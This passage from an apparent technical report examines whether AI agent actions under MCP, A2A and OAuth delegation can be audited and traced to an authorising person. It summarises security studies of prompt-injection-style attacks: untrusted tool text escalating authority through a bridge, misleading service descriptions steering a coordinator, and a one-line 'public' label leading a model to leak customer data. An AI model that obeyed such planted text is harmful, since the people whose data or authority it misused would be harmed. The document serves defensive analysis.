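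The supplier can also break the link without violating any standard. W3C's rules allow a service at the edge of a secure network to discard an incoming trace identifier and start a new trace. This protects the service from outsiders who send false or excessive trace data. An investigator can then connect the two traces only if the supplier recorded both identifiers.

### Why a trace is not an audit trail

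Engineers use traces mainly to find slow or faulty parts of a system. Incomplete records are usually good enough for that, but an auditor may need a record that is missing.

MCP does not require traces. The July specification sets the format of the trace fields only for messages that include them, and a server must accept a request without them. If one program drops the fields, the trace splits in two.

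Many operators also keep only a random sample of their traces, because storing all of them is expensive. If a company keeps one in ten, there is a 10% chance that it kept the trace of the faulty order. If three systems each sampled this way independently, they would keep all three parts of the trace for only one task in a thousand. The flag at the end of `traceparent` reduces this problem by letting later systems follow the first one's choice to keep or drop the whole trace.

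Some monitoring systems wait until a task ends and then keep the traces that show errors or long delays. That would not help here either, because the order for 900 units ran quickly and without an error.

A `traceparent` value is also plain text without a signature. Any program that handles the message can remove it, replace it or copy one from another task, and whoever stores the spans can edit them later. Storing them in a tamper-evident log would prevent later edits, but would not show whether a value was already false when it was recorded. MCP programs also choose their own names, and Model Context Protocol warns that the protocol does not verify these names and that developers should not rely on them for security decisions. A call labelled `office-agent` could have come from any program with access to the server.

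The trace fields do not include the contents of a call. A span can include the tool's arguments and results, but the operator may omit them to protect personal or commercial data. Without them, the trace would show that the agent checked the stock and then contacted the supplier, but not the stock figure or the quantity ordered.

The protocols' records also don't show whether an action was permitted. A parent link shows which step led to another, but not whether a manager approved the order. To establish approval, an auditor needs the permission grant itself and a reliable way to match it to the call. Some proposals for a shared audit record would add links between grants and calls, but neither protocol requires them today.

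### How the specifications score on audit

Kang and Diponegoro checked the specifications of five protocols for six features that groups of agents would need to govern themselves: membership, deliberation, voting, preservation of dissent, escalation to a human, and audit. A protocol received two points for each feature its specification fully defined, one for partial coverage, and none if the feature was absent, for a maximum of 12.

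| Protocol | Audit | Human escalation | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP (2025-11-25) | Partial | Absent | 1 |
| A2A (1.0.1) | Absent | Absent | 1 |
| Agent Communication Protocol | Absent | Absent | 2 |
| Agent Network Protocol | Absent | Absent | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Partial | Absent | 2 |

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registering agents and their reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. It received its point for audit because blockchains are designed to make tampering detectable, but the draft does not define which events someone would need to reconstruct a decision.

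The totals are a poor measure of auditability because four of the six features concern collective decisions, such as votes, which a glove order doesn't need. The audit column is more relevant, and its test was strict. The protocol itself had to produce tamper-evident logs from which someone could reconstruct the decision exactly, and none of the five did.

The distinction between "partial" and "absent" is less reliable. MCP received its point for session state and structured replies to tool calls. A2A also returns structured replies, with task identifiers and states, but received no points. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that the "partial" grade involves judgement, and this example suggests that the grade cannot be used to rank the two protocols on audit.

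Kang and Diponegoro's analysis describes specifications as of June 2026, so it also predates MCP's July version. That version removed sessions, which were half the basis for the point MCP received. The new trace fields would probably not make up for the loss, because Kang and Diponegoro gave A2A no credit for the correlation identifiers in its Traceability extension.

Kang and Diponegoro mark human escalation as "absent" in MCP because the protocol has no standard way to send a decision to someone with authority when, for example, the risk is high. MCP servers can ask the user for input in the middle of a call, but the paper does not count this as escalation. A company can program its host to require a manager's approval above 500 units, but it has to invent its own way of recording that rule, and a supplier's software would not recognise it.

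They also judged only the text of the specifications, and a particular installation may do much better. They mention that Amazon's platform for running agents, Bedrock AgentCore, includes audit logging through a separate Amazon service. But that logging is a feature of the product, so it would not carry over if an agent moved to another company's platform.

### Should MCP define its own log?

MCP is phasing out its logging feature, which lets a server send log messages to the client. A stock server could use it to warn the office agent's host that the server's figures were three days old. Under the July version, a server may send these messages only for requests in which the client asks for them. The feature still works, and the maintainers cannot remove it before 28 July 2027, according to Jaiswal's *MCP 2026-07-28* (2026).

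Van Gent (2026), in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, gives the maintainers' reasons for deprecating logging in MCP. Developers already have mature, widely used logging tools. Local servers can write to the standard error stream, where programs usually send diagnostic messages, and other servers can use OpenTelemetry. A separate logging system inside MCP adds work for everyone who builds a client or server, and Van Gent considers its benefits too small to justify that work.

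In September 2026, Duraphe made the opposite complaint in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, published on the website of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Duraphe writes that MCP lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, and that companies often discover only after an incident that they cannot establish what an agent did or who authorised it. Duraphe does welcome another addition in the July release, which lets a company's IT department decide centrally which agents may use which systems.

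The complaint about tracing is slightly overstated, because the July version does standardise the trace fields, though it leaves them optional. Duraphe is right that there is a gap in logging, but keeping the old logging feature would not have filled it. The server chose what to report, the client could ignore it, and no rule required a message when an agent placed an order or a person approved one. An auditor loses little from the feature's removal except a standard way for a client to receive warnings from another company's server.

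OpenTelemetry gives companies a common format for monitoring data and a way to move it between systems, but it does not fill the gap either. A company can use it correctly and still omit quantities, discard most traces and delete the rest after a week. Auditors need a minimum list of events and fields that companies must record, and a rule on how long to keep them. The list could use OpenTelemetry's format, so Van Gent's argument against a second logging system does not rule it out.

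In their March 2026 roadmap, Model Context Protocol (MCP) maintainers named audit trails among the problems that companies encounter with the protocol. They expected most of the work on these problems to become extensions, to keep the core protocol small. The Agentic AI Foundation also lists execution tracing, correlation across systems, and audit and forensics among its areas of work. An extension would let companies with strict requirements adopt a common record without imposing it on hobbyists' servers. But as with A2A's Traceability extension, if the supplier's software did not support it, the buyer's records would still not include what the supplier's system recorded.

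## Can an agent's action be traced to the person who authorised it?

An investigator can usually trace an agent's action to an account, but often not to a person who approved that particular action. In the supplies order, the investigator must establish which software sent the order for 900 units, whom it was acting for, and what that person had permitted. Agents use many kinds of credential, and most prove only one or two of these facts. Edwards calls identity and delegation the least settled layers of the agent protocols.

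### Shared passwords and API keys

If the employee gives the office agent their own password for the supplier's website, the supplier's log will record the agent's order as if the employee had placed it. Fisher and Galluzzo's August 2026 NIST post, *Back to the Future*, says this has quickly become a common way to give agents access. The same problem arises when an agent runs on the employee's laptop under the employee's account.

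An API key, a secret string that a service issues to a customer, is little better. Anyone who holds the key can use it, so the log shows only that someone used the laboratory's key. Fisher and Galluzzo want each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the person or system that operates it.

### OAuth access tokens

MCP's authorisation rules are based on OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may see a user's calendar. The user signs in to an authorisation server and approves the request. The server gives the app an access token, which the app presents to the calendar service, so the app never needs the user's password.

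The office agent's token for the laboratory's ordering server might contain:

```
{"iss": "https://login.lab.example",
 "aud": "https://orders.lab.example",
 "exp": 1796466600,
 "client_id": "office-agent",
 "sub": "employee-27",
 "scope": "orders:create"}
```

The token's first three fields give the server that issued it, the service that should accept it, and its expiry time. In the scheme Kasselman and colleagues propose, `client_id` identifies the agent and `sub` identifies the person it acts for. The `scope` field lists what the agent may do.

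This one token covers all three facts, but it is weakest on permission. The scope `orders:create` lets the agent place orders and sets no limit on quantity, so it covers 900 units as well as 90. An OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows more detail:

```
"authorization_details": [
  {"type": "supplies_order", "item": "gloves", "max_quantity": 90}]
```

With this limit in the token, the ordering server could refuse an order for 900 units, and an auditor could later compare it with the permission. But each service defines its own fields, so an agent that deals with ten suppliers may need ten formats.

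Access tokens can also be stolen. Many are bearer tokens, which *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* (Flanagan, 2026) compares to cash because anyone who has one can use it. If a thief used the office agent's token, the log would still name the office agent. Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), another OAuth extension, makes a stolen token useless by itself because the sender must also prove that it holds a matching cryptographic key.

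MCP's 2026-07-28 version makes it easier to establish which authorisation server granted a permission. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, clients must now check the issuer's name in any reply that includes it, and may not reuse one server's client credentials with another. The same version describes how clients can request refresh tokens, which let them obtain new access tokens without asking the user again. When an agent needs more permissions, its client should keep the ones it has already requested.

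An agent may act in the evening on an approval given that morning, using a token that combines several approvals. The token does not show which approval covered which permission, so an investigator needs the authorisation server's log to find out.

### Approval by the company

MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension lets a company approve connections centrally. An employee signs in once to the company's identity provider, the system that handles its logins. The MCP client exchanges proof of that login for a signed grant, called an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG). It then exchanges the grant for an access token at the MCP server's authorisation server.

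The token shows that the laboratory's policy allowed this employee to use this client with this server. It does not show that anyone approved a particular order, or that the employee agreed to the connection, since they may never have seen a consent screen. The person who authorised the agent may be an administrator who set the policy months earlier.

The method works only when every authorisation server involved trusts the same identity provider. Kasselman and colleagues describe this arrangement as typical of a company that connects its own employees to several online services. A supplier does not share an identity provider with most of its customers.

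### Workload identities

A workload is a running program, and a workload identity proves which program is calling. The most widely used system is SPIFFE, whose identifiers look like web addresses, such as `spiffe://lab.example/office-agent`. A SPIFFE system checks evidence about the program, such as where it is running, before issuing a short-lived credential (a certificate or token). The IETF's WIMSE working group is developing a more general version of the same model.

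A workload identity contains nothing about the employee or the order, and a verified identity does not limit what an agent delegates to others. Kasselman and colleagues therefore combine workload identity with OAuth. The agent uses its workload identity to authenticate itself to the authorisation server, which issues an OAuth token containing the employee's identity and the permissions.

Gateways make an agent's actions harder to trace. When two programs exchange certificates as they connect, each can verify the other, but a gateway between them accepts the agent's connection and opens a separate one to the server. The server then receives the gateway's certificate instead of the agent's. So a gateway that the laboratory installed to improve its own logs could remove the agent's identity from the supplier's logs.

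Signing each message avoids the problem, because the signature passes through the gateway with the message. WIMSE's method for signing web requests also covers a digital fingerprint of the request's contents. If the supplier kept the signed request, it could later prove that a program holding the office agent's key had sent the number 900.

The signature would not show why the agent chose that number. Kasselman and colleagues bar the language model from accessing the agent's credentials, so that hidden instructions cannot make the model reveal those credentials. The credential therefore identifies the program around the model, but not which model or instructions produced the order.

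### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder can show to others. The laboratory could issue one that allows its purchasing agent to order up to 500 units until Friday. The supplier could check the laboratory's signature without having an account with the laboratory or sharing an identity provider with it, which makes these credentials attractive for organisations with no existing relationship.

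The holder often has a decentralised identifier, which shows that the same key holder has returned, but not who that is. The supplier also needs a reason to trust the credential's issuer, and software that can read the credential. Flanagan (2026) notes in *SPICE* that different standards communities have developed overlapping models, formats and terminology for such credentials.

Some developers are adapting credentials for agents. According to W3C's *CCG Atlantic* minutes (2026), the company Vouched demonstrated MCP-I, a framework with credentials for delegation and an audit trail, in April 2026. Vouched has donated the specification to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry body.

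### Agent Cards, Web Bot Auth and payment mandates

A2A 1.0 lets an operator sign its Agent Card, so the office agent can check that the supplier's card is unaltered and came from the holder of the supplier's key. The signature does not cover the messages that follow. It identifies the agent that receives the task but gives the supplier no information about who is calling.

With Web Bot Auth, the calling agent signs its web requests, and the website checks each signature with a public key that the agent's operator publishes. The signature identifies only the calling agent, and it need not cover the contents of the request, such as the quantity ordered.

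A payment mandate is a signed record of what a buyer approved. The first version of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), released in September 2025, had one kind of mandate for a buyer who is present and approves a specific basket, and another for an absent buyer who sets limits in advance. A mandate for a basket of 900 units would be strong evidence that someone with access to the employee's signing key approved that quantity.

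| Credential | Which software is calling? | Whom does it act for? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared password | Not shown | The account holder, who appears to act in person | Anything the account holder may do |
| API key | Not shown | The account that owns the key | Often everything the service offers |
| OAuth access token | The registered client | The user, if there is one | Broad scopes, or detailed limits if the service supports them |
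| Token from Enterprise-Managed Authorization | The registered client | The employee | What company policy allows |
| Workload identity | The running program | Not shown | Not shown |
| Verifiable credential | Depends on the issuer | Depends on the issuer | Depends on the issuer |
| Signed Agent Card | Not shown, since it describes the agent being called | Not shown | Not shown |
| Web Bot Auth signature | The operator's agent | Not shown | Not shown |
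| AP2 payment mandate | Not its main purpose | The buyer | A specific purchase, or limits on one |

### A delegation chain, step by step

Suppose the office agent delegates ordering to a sub-agent, the purchasing agent, which must use the laboratory's ordering server. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines a way to record this chain of delegation. An agent sends the authorisation server a token for the person it acts for and, optionally, a second token that identifies the agent. The server returns a new token for the next step.

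The office agent goes first. It sends the employee's token and its own, and receives one that it can use with the purchasing agent:

```
{"iss": "https://login.lab.example",
 "aud": "https://purchasing.lab.example",
 "exp": 1796466600,
 "sub": "employee-27",
 "scope": "orders:create",
 "act": {"sub": "office-agent"}}
```

The `act` claim, short for "actor", names the agent that is acting for the employee. The office agent passes this token to the purchasing agent along with the task. The purchasing agent then exchanges it, together with its own token, for one that the ordering server will accept:

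```
{"iss": "https://login.lab.example",
 "aud": "https://orders.lab.example",
 "exp": 1796466900,
 "sub": "employee-27",
 "scope": "orders:create",
 "act": {"sub": "purchasing-agent",
         "act": {"sub": "office-agent"}}}
```

The outer `act` identifies the current actor, and each `act` nested inside it identifies an earlier one. The ordering server can read that the purchasing agent is calling on behalf of employee 27 and that the office agent handled the task before it. The token doesn't show when the office agent passed on the task, what permissions the office agent had at the time, or what the employee originally asked for. The order itself includes the quantity, but the token doesn't show whether the employee approved it.

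Under RFC 8693, the ordering server must consider only the current actor and the token's main fields when deciding whether to accept the order, because earlier actors in the chain are "informational only". If the laboratory found a fault in the office agent and wanted to block any order that passed through it, the ordering server would have to ignore the office agent's name, although the authorisation server could still refuse to issue the token. The nested claims that name earlier actors are therefore more useful for an audit than for oversight at the ordering server.

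The auditor also has to trust the authorisation server, which writes and signs the chain. The agents do not sign any part of it, so a faulty or compromised server could list an agent that never took part.

The delegation chain may also be missing. If the purchasing agent sends the employee's token but not its own, the new token names the employee as its subject and has no record of delegation, so the ordering server treats the caller as the employee. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, and RFC 8693 allows it as well as delegation. An investigator who finds a token without an `act` claim therefore cannot conclude that the employee placed the order in person.

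Cancelling access is difficult too, because an exchange does not tightly link the old token to the new one. If the employee noticed the mistake and withdrew the office agent's access, the purchasing agent's token might keep working until it expired. In the examples given by Jones and colleagues, one new token lasts a minute and another lasts an hour, which is long enough for an agent to place many orders.

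CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, says in *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* that most deployments have no authorisation record equivalent to a call stack, the list a program keeps of which function called which.

### Proposals for a stronger chain

In the Internet-Draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) propose rules for building, checking and preserving the chain. They argue that every exchange can be valid while the whole path still has no standard form that the next server or an auditor can rely on. Their draft would give each workflow one identifier that stays the same through every exchange.

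The draft offers two levels of evidence. In the simpler one, the authorisation server attests to the chain, much as it does now. In the stronger one, each agent signs its own step, and each new token includes a fingerprint that depends on the earlier steps. Nobody could then plausibly deny the purchasing agent's part, provided someone had kept the signed proofs.

Even a verified chain would not show whether the order was sensible, because the draft does not cover the safety of a request's contents. Separate branches also appear in different tokens, so if the office agent sent a second sub-agent to compare prices, an auditor would have to put the two branches together.

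Transaction tokens are more useful for protecting the quantity. This proposed OAuth format ties a permission to one transaction and its details, such as the amount. Once the ordering server has accepted an order for 90 units, it could exchange the access token for a transaction token that its internal services accept only for that order. A service that tried to change the number to 900 would need a new token. But if the number was already wrong when the order arrived, the token would preserve the mistake.

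### When the supplier accepts only another format

The ordering server now has to send the purchase to the supplier, whose system may not accept the laboratory's tokens. What the supplier can read depends on the credential it requires:

| The supplier accepts | What its server can read |
|---|---|
| Tokens from its own authorisation server | The employee and the agents, if both companies' servers copy those fields |
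| An API key | The laboratory's account |
| A Web Bot Auth signature | Which operator's agent sent the request |
| A verifiable credential | Whatever the issuer included |

OAuth has a proposed method for the first case. The laboratory's authorisation server issues a signed grant, and the supplier's authorisation server exchanges it for its own token. This can preserve the chain, but *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that existing specifications do not define a consistent way to represent actors across these grants and tokens. The laboratory's server might put the office agent in `act` while the supplier's server looked for it in `client_id`.

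The supplier must also decide whether to trust the laboratory's server. According to the Internet-Draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), the two organisations usually have no prior agreement about the interaction. A valid signature proves that the laboratory's server issued the grant, but not that the laboratory checked its agents carefully.

With an API key, the supplier can trace an order only as far as the laboratory. The supplier's record might show an order from the laboratory's account at 10:02, while the names of the employee and both agents remain in the laboratory's logs. If five agents shared the key and ordered gloves in the same minute, the time alone would not show which agent placed which order. The laboratory would need to record which token led to each use of the key, and both companies would need to store a common order number.

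Sweeney (2026), an engineer who replied to the proposal for an IETF working group on auditing agents, asked for guidance on how a delegation chain should continue when one step uses an API key, a cookie or a custom session token. An audit standard that covered only OAuth would miss such steps.

Converting the chain into another format only partly solves the problem, because the supplier then relies on the converter to have copied the chain correctly. A program that turns an OAuth token into a verifiable credential does not have the key of the laboratory's authorisation server, so it has to sign the new credential itself. It could attach the original token as evidence, but the supplier would need software to check it, and if it is a bearer token, anyone who obtained it could use it until it expired.

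### Where the standards work stands

MCP's maintainers made agent identity one of the five priorities in their August 2026 roadmap. Soria Parra and Delimarsky explain that MCP's authorisation is still designed for a person who approves access in a browser, but callers are increasingly agents running in the cloud. The maintainers plan to finish support for DPoP and define a standard path for identity and delegation. It would let a program exchange its workload identity for an access token, and also use ID-JAG and token exchange.

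These plans are for versions after the 2026-07-28 specification. Even if they succeed, A2A will still let each operator choose which credentials its agent accepts, so a supplier could follow A2A 1.0 and accept only API keys.

At the IETF, the problem is too many proposals. Minutes of the OAuth group's 1 June meeting (IETF, 2026) record 32 drafts about agents in six months, seven of them on delegation. Participants asked whether to combine the seven or whether it was too early. By August, one count of all individual drafts proposed for the group had passed 70, according to Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026).

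The OAuth group held extra meetings in September and planned more for October. One on 14 September covered a proposal to sign web requests as an alternative to DPoP. Flanagan cautions that the group can discuss a proposal without accepting it as a standard. The draft by Prasad and colleagues is still an individual proposal, and it expires on 17 December 2026 unless they renew it.

In November, the OAuth and WIMSE groups met jointly at IETF 127 in San Francisco and discussed what an OAuth client identifier refers to. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that people have often failed to distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. If the laboratory runs 20 copies of the office agent and all of them appear as `office-agent`, an investigator cannot tell from the token which copy misread the stock.

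NIST recommends that companies build on standards they already have. Its February concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). Drawing on those responses, Fisher and Galluzzo's August post recommends OAuth and SPIFFE as a foundation, with WIMSE and ID-JAG adding to them. It also warns against long-lived keys and broad permissions, which caused security problems well before agents existed.

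That advice suits a company that controls its own agents and login system. It is less complete for the supplies order, because the existing standards do not fully define a chain across several systems, as McGuinness and Prasad and colleagues have shown. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that consumer agents are harder still. A business has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves, and may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared a password.

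Asking the person to approve every step would produce more evidence but make it less reliable. Fisher and Galluzzo compare the problem to attacks in which criminals send so many login requests that the victim eventually approves one. People who receive constant requests from an agent may likewise click "allow" without reading. The log would then contain a valid approval for 900 units from an employee who had not made a real decision about them.

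A better design would make these requests only for unusual actions, such as a large order, and show the quantity. Kasselman and colleagues suggest a protocol called CIBA that lets an authorisation server ask for approval through the employee's phone and then issue a grant that others can verify. They note that CIBA is not well suited to approvals needed in the middle of a task, which is when an agent is likely to find that the order should be larger than expected.

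### The privacy cost

The identifiers that help an investigator find the person behind an agent can also help others find that person. Flanagan argues that agents can reveal more about people than ordinary web browsing does. Visits to several airline websites suggest that someone wants to travel, but their instructions to an agent might also reveal a medical condition, a spending limit and a job interview they want to hide from their employer.

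Flanagan is especially concerned about identifiers that let different services connect one person's activities. A data broker could use them to combine a person's purchases, job applications and medical appointments. Requiring every agent to carry its user's identity would create this risk for everyone in order to help investigate a few disputes.

A service can often check an agent's authority without knowing who granted it. The supplier needs to know that the laboratory will pay for the order, but not which employee asked for it. Jones and colleagues allow a token to identify its user by a pseudonym. The laboratory could give the supplier a code such as `buyer-8c1f`, use a different code with every other supplier, and keep a list of which employee each code stands for. If 900 units arrived, the supplier could quote the code and the laboratory could look up the employee.

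The draft by Prasad and colleagues would let companies limit what they disclose about agents in a similar way. A token could show the whole chain, selected agents or only the current one. *SD-JWT-based Verifiable Digital Credentials* (Terbu, Fett and Campbell, 2026) defines a credential format that supports selective disclosure, which lets a holder reveal some fields and withhold others.

These methods make the audit depend on whoever keeps the hidden information. If the laboratory deleted its list of codes after a month, nobody could trace an older order to an employee. Security practice can cause a similar loss. To protect users if a log leaks, Kasselman and colleagues recommend that servers record only a token's identifier or fingerprint. But an auditor cannot recover the delegation chain from a fingerprint, so the authorisation server has to keep a record of what the token contained.

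For a company's agents, the employer can hold this information and release it in a dispute. A private customer has no employer to do this, and the obvious substitute is the agent's provider. The provider would then hold a record linking the customer to every service the agent had used, which is the kind of correlation Flanagan wants to prevent.

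## What is lost when a task passes from one protocol to another?

Each record or credential that MCP and A2A define belongs to a single connection. In the supplies order, the stock query travels over an MCP connection and the order over an A2A connection. The office agent's host links the two, so what an investigator can learn about how the task passed between them depends on what the host kept.

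In June 2026, Zheng and colleagues examined such crossings with AgentThread, a framework that checks protocols for security failures both singly and in pairs.

### From specification text to counterexample

AgentThread starts from each protocol's specification, schemas, examples and SDK documentation, which are collected by hand and ranked in case they conflict. Partly automated software then extracts every rule that affects behaviour or security, and records where the rule comes from, whom it binds, and how strong it is ("must", "should", "may" or unspecified). A validator rejects any rule whose source text does not appear in the document.

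The software next turns the rules into steps. Each step specifies who acts, under what conditions, and what changes as a result. In one MCP step, the host calls a tool that reads files, and the system's state changes from "no local file read" to "local file read". A compiler translates the steps into TLA+, a language for describing how a system can move between states. If a rule has two plausible meanings, the model includes both.

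A program called TLC then tries the possible sequences of up to 12 operations and looks for a counterexample, which is a sequence that breaks a stated security property. In one counterexample for MCP, which requires no attacker, a client opens and closes a session but its credential stays valid. In one for A2A, an agent receives a limited permission and passes on a broader one.

A counterexample proves that the written rules allow a bad outcome, but the software might still prevent it. The researchers wrote adapters that translate each step of the counterexample into a call to a real SDK, then replayed the steps to see whether the SDK reached the same bad state. Where an SDK had no feature to run, they searched its source code to confirm the feature was missing.

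The researchers call a failure a violation only if the specification uses "must" for the requirement. If it uses "should", the failure is a gap in a recommendation. If the specification doesn't cover the requirement, the protocol has failed only the researchers' own standard.

### What the checks found

Zheng and colleagues applied 11 checks to each of five protocols: MCP, A2A, the Agent Network Protocol, the Agent Communication Protocol and the Agent Client Protocol. Of the 55 combinations, 35 failed, 10 passed and 10 did not apply. All five protocols failed on audit completeness and on the protection of credentials and registries. MCP and A2A failed on audit completeness without breaking their own rules, because MCP only recommended logging and A2A did not require an audit record.

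The researchers also ran 80 implementation tests: 64 on the five SDKs, 7 on MCP's reference servers and 9 on combinations of protocols. The tests confirmed 12 of the 35 findings in software, including the audit gap in MCP, A2A and the Agent Communication Protocol. For the other two protocols, the paper's results tables are inconsistent about whether the tests confirmed the audit gap, so 12 may be an undercount.

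For the combinations, the researchers joined two protocol models through a bridge and checked whether security properties survived the crossing. They built eight such models with 43 security obligations, and found counterexamples to 30:

| Pair | Obligations | Counterexamples | Checked in software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | No |
| Chained MCP servers | 7 | 5 | Yes |
| MCP and Agent Client Protocol | 6 | 4 | Partly, mostly by reading source code |
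| A2A and Agent Communication Protocol | 5 | 3 | No |
| MCP and Agent Communication Protocol | 4 | 3 | No |
| Agent Network Protocol and MCP | 4 | 3 | No |
| Agent Network Protocol and A2A | 4 | 3 | No |
| Federated A2A networks | 4 | 2 | No |

The 30 failures out of 43 obligations do not measure how often real deployments fail. The ratio depends on which obligations are included, and 12 of them are controls on the bridge's own conduct, such as whether it hides delegation records. Adding a dozen easy controls would have lowered the ratio without making any deployment safer. Two of the eight models also join a protocol to itself, so some of the failures do not come from mixing protocols.

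### Three failures that recur

Some failures come from hidden intermediaries. If the supplier's agent forwards the order to a wholesaler's agent, the laboratory sees only its own task with the supplier. The laboratory can check that connection thoroughly and learn nothing about the wholesaler. Zheng and colleagues found the same problem in chained MCP servers and in A2A networks that pass work to one another.

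Other failures occur when two protocols treat consent or authority differently and the bridge translates between them without flagging the difference. For example, an employee might approve one call to an ordering tool, and the bridge might turn that approval into permission for another agent to place orders. Each protocol's log can then contain a valid permission, although nobody agreed to the broader one.

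The third problem is that verifying an agent's identity does not establish what the agent may do or whether its message is safe. The Agent Network Protocol has the strongest identity checks of the five, yet it failed three of the four obligations when combined with MCP and three when combined with A2A. The supplier could be certain that the laboratory's agent sent the order and still not know whether anyone had approved 900 gloves.

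### Who is responsible for the bridge?

The MCP-to-A2A model combines a weakness from each protocol. Untrusted text from an MCP tool influences the bridge, which then gives an A2A agent more authority than the original grant allowed. MCP's records cover the tool call and A2A's cover the delegation, but the bridge is outside both audit scopes, so neither set of records shows how the text led to the extra authority. Two of the researchers, Zheng and Zhang, had described this kind of failure in *AgentRFC* (March 2026) and argued that analysing either protocol alone could not reveal it.

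To find out who should prevent such failures, Zheng and colleagues compiled 35 records of who owns each control and whether the SDK enforces it. The Agent Network Protocol's identity check was the only security control with both an owner and enforcement. Of the 32 gaps, 18 were duties that the specifications assigned but no SDK enforced. The specifications do not assign anyone the duty of preventing failures at the bridge.

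This also makes the failures hard to fix. A researcher can report a bug in an SDK to its maintainers, but a failure that spans two protocols and a bridge may have no single maintainer who can fix the whole path. The maintainers of each part can reasonably reply that their own part works as designed.

The bridge still has an operator, the laboratory, which runs the office agent's host and can log everything that passes through it. But no specification lists what the laboratory must log there, so the supplier cannot assume those records exist.

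### How much weight the models can bear

The models are small. The one for MCP and A2A has two sessions, three agents, three capabilities and eight messages. A counterexample found in a model this size also applies to larger systems that follow the same rules, because they can go through the same sequence. Passing a check is weaker evidence that a larger system would pass too, since a failure might need more agents or more steps.

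The choice of checks matters more, because Zheng and colleagues decided which properties an agent protocol ought to have, and some protocols were not designed to have them. Most of the pairs, including MCP with A2A, also exist only as models. Tests confirmed weaknesses in the two SDKs separately, but nobody ran the full sequence through a real bridge.

The results are also based on older versions of the protocols, MCP 2025-11-25 and A2A SDK 0.3.25. MCP has since removed protocol-level sessions, so the counterexample in which a credential outlives its session no longer applies in that form.

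The delegation problem, however, remains in A2A 1.0. In *A2ABreak*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) built a model of version 1.0.0 from 929 statements in its specification, and assumed that every participant followed the rules and used all the optional protections. Automated checks accepted 16 possible vulnerabilities. The researchers rejected four of these and removed one duplicate, which left 11.

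One of the 11 is directly relevant to audit. A2A 1.0.0 establishes identity separately on each connection, and its messages have no field for the person who started the task or the agents that handled it earlier. If the supplier's agent passes the order to a wholesaler, the wholesaler's agent can identify the supplier but not the laboratory. When the wholesaler's agent asks for authorisation, the request travels back along the chain without identifying the agent that needs it, so to the employee it may appear to come from the office agent. Lotfi and colleagues propose a signed token that names the originator and the whole chain, and they are working with A2A's steering committee on changes to the specification.

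### Evidence from running systems

These two studies show what the rules allow, not how often records go missing in practice. Field evidence is scarce, but one account describes a system that used both protocols.

Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026), in *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, describe agents that checked the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product. One agent coordinated several others through A2A, and they called tools through MCP. Every tool call left a log entry, but the entries did not contain the case number the lender used for its decisions, so an auditor who started from a rejected application could not reliably find the document checks and policy lookups behind it. Internal audit discovered the problem, which the system's own monitoring had missed.

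The lender fixed it by requiring a case number on every tool call. Auditors could then use that number alone to reconstruct all the tool calls in a case, but developers had to change and retest every existing tool. Guda and colleagues conclude that companies need to design for audit before building their tools.

Their account has limits as evidence because they are consultants describing their own deployment, the lender's records are confidential, and they do not say how many cases were affected. The fix also relied on the lender's power to change every tool, whereas the laboratory cannot change the supplier's tools.

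A controlled experiment by Liu, Gai and colleagues (2026), reported in *Agent-Canary-Mas*, gives some idea of how much the missing links matter. They ran 975 pairs of business tasks, each with a normal version and one in which a participant misused an ordinary protocol feature. In one task, a service published a misleading description so that a coordinating agent would ask it whether a payment had been approved. When a task ended in harm, the researchers asked a language model to name the agent responsible, first using only the protocol's own records and then with additional records that linked the agents' actions.

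The scores below combine the share of named agents that were responsible with the share of responsible agents that the model named. A perfect score is 100%.

| Protocol | Protocol's own records | With links added |
|---|---|---|
| A2A | 20.0% | 100.0% |
| Agent Network Protocol | 0.0% | 93.9% |
| Bot Coordination Service (BCS) | 69.0% | 92.6% |
| Average | 29.7% | 95.5% |

The A2A records listed what agents had advertised and exchanged, but did not adequately show why the coordinator chose a particular agent, which agent first relied on its answer, or what changed as a result. BCS did better, plausibly because a central coordinator records the membership and routing of each session, though several of the researchers work at Ant Group, which makes BCS.

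Liu and colleagues tested each protocol separately, so their scores do not measure what is lost when a task passes from one protocol to another. They also designed both the attacks and the additional records, which may help explain the near-perfect scores. Their test system could collect evidence from every agent, whereas two companies would first have to agree to share it.

*Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) tested a crossing from MCP to A2A with live models. In each of 480 trials, a model received a customer record through MCP and decided whether to send a message to a remote A2A agent. With no label on the record, Claude Sonnet 5 copied customer details into the message in 5 of 40 trials. When the record began with a line marking it as public and fine to share, it did so in 37 of 40. GPT-5.6 Terra copied no customer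 details in either case.

Mahapatra measured leaked data in an artificial setup on a single computer, but the results show why the bridge needs its own record. Whether the same customer details crossed the bridge depended on the model and one line of text, and the A2A message alone would not reveal that line. Mahapatra could compare the two sides because the test software recorded both protocols in one ordered log.

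Other comparisons have examined the protocols individually. For example, *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (Louck, Stulman and Dvir, 2025) tested the Agent Communication Protocol and a system called CORAL, and assessed A2A from published work.

### The supplies order, record by record

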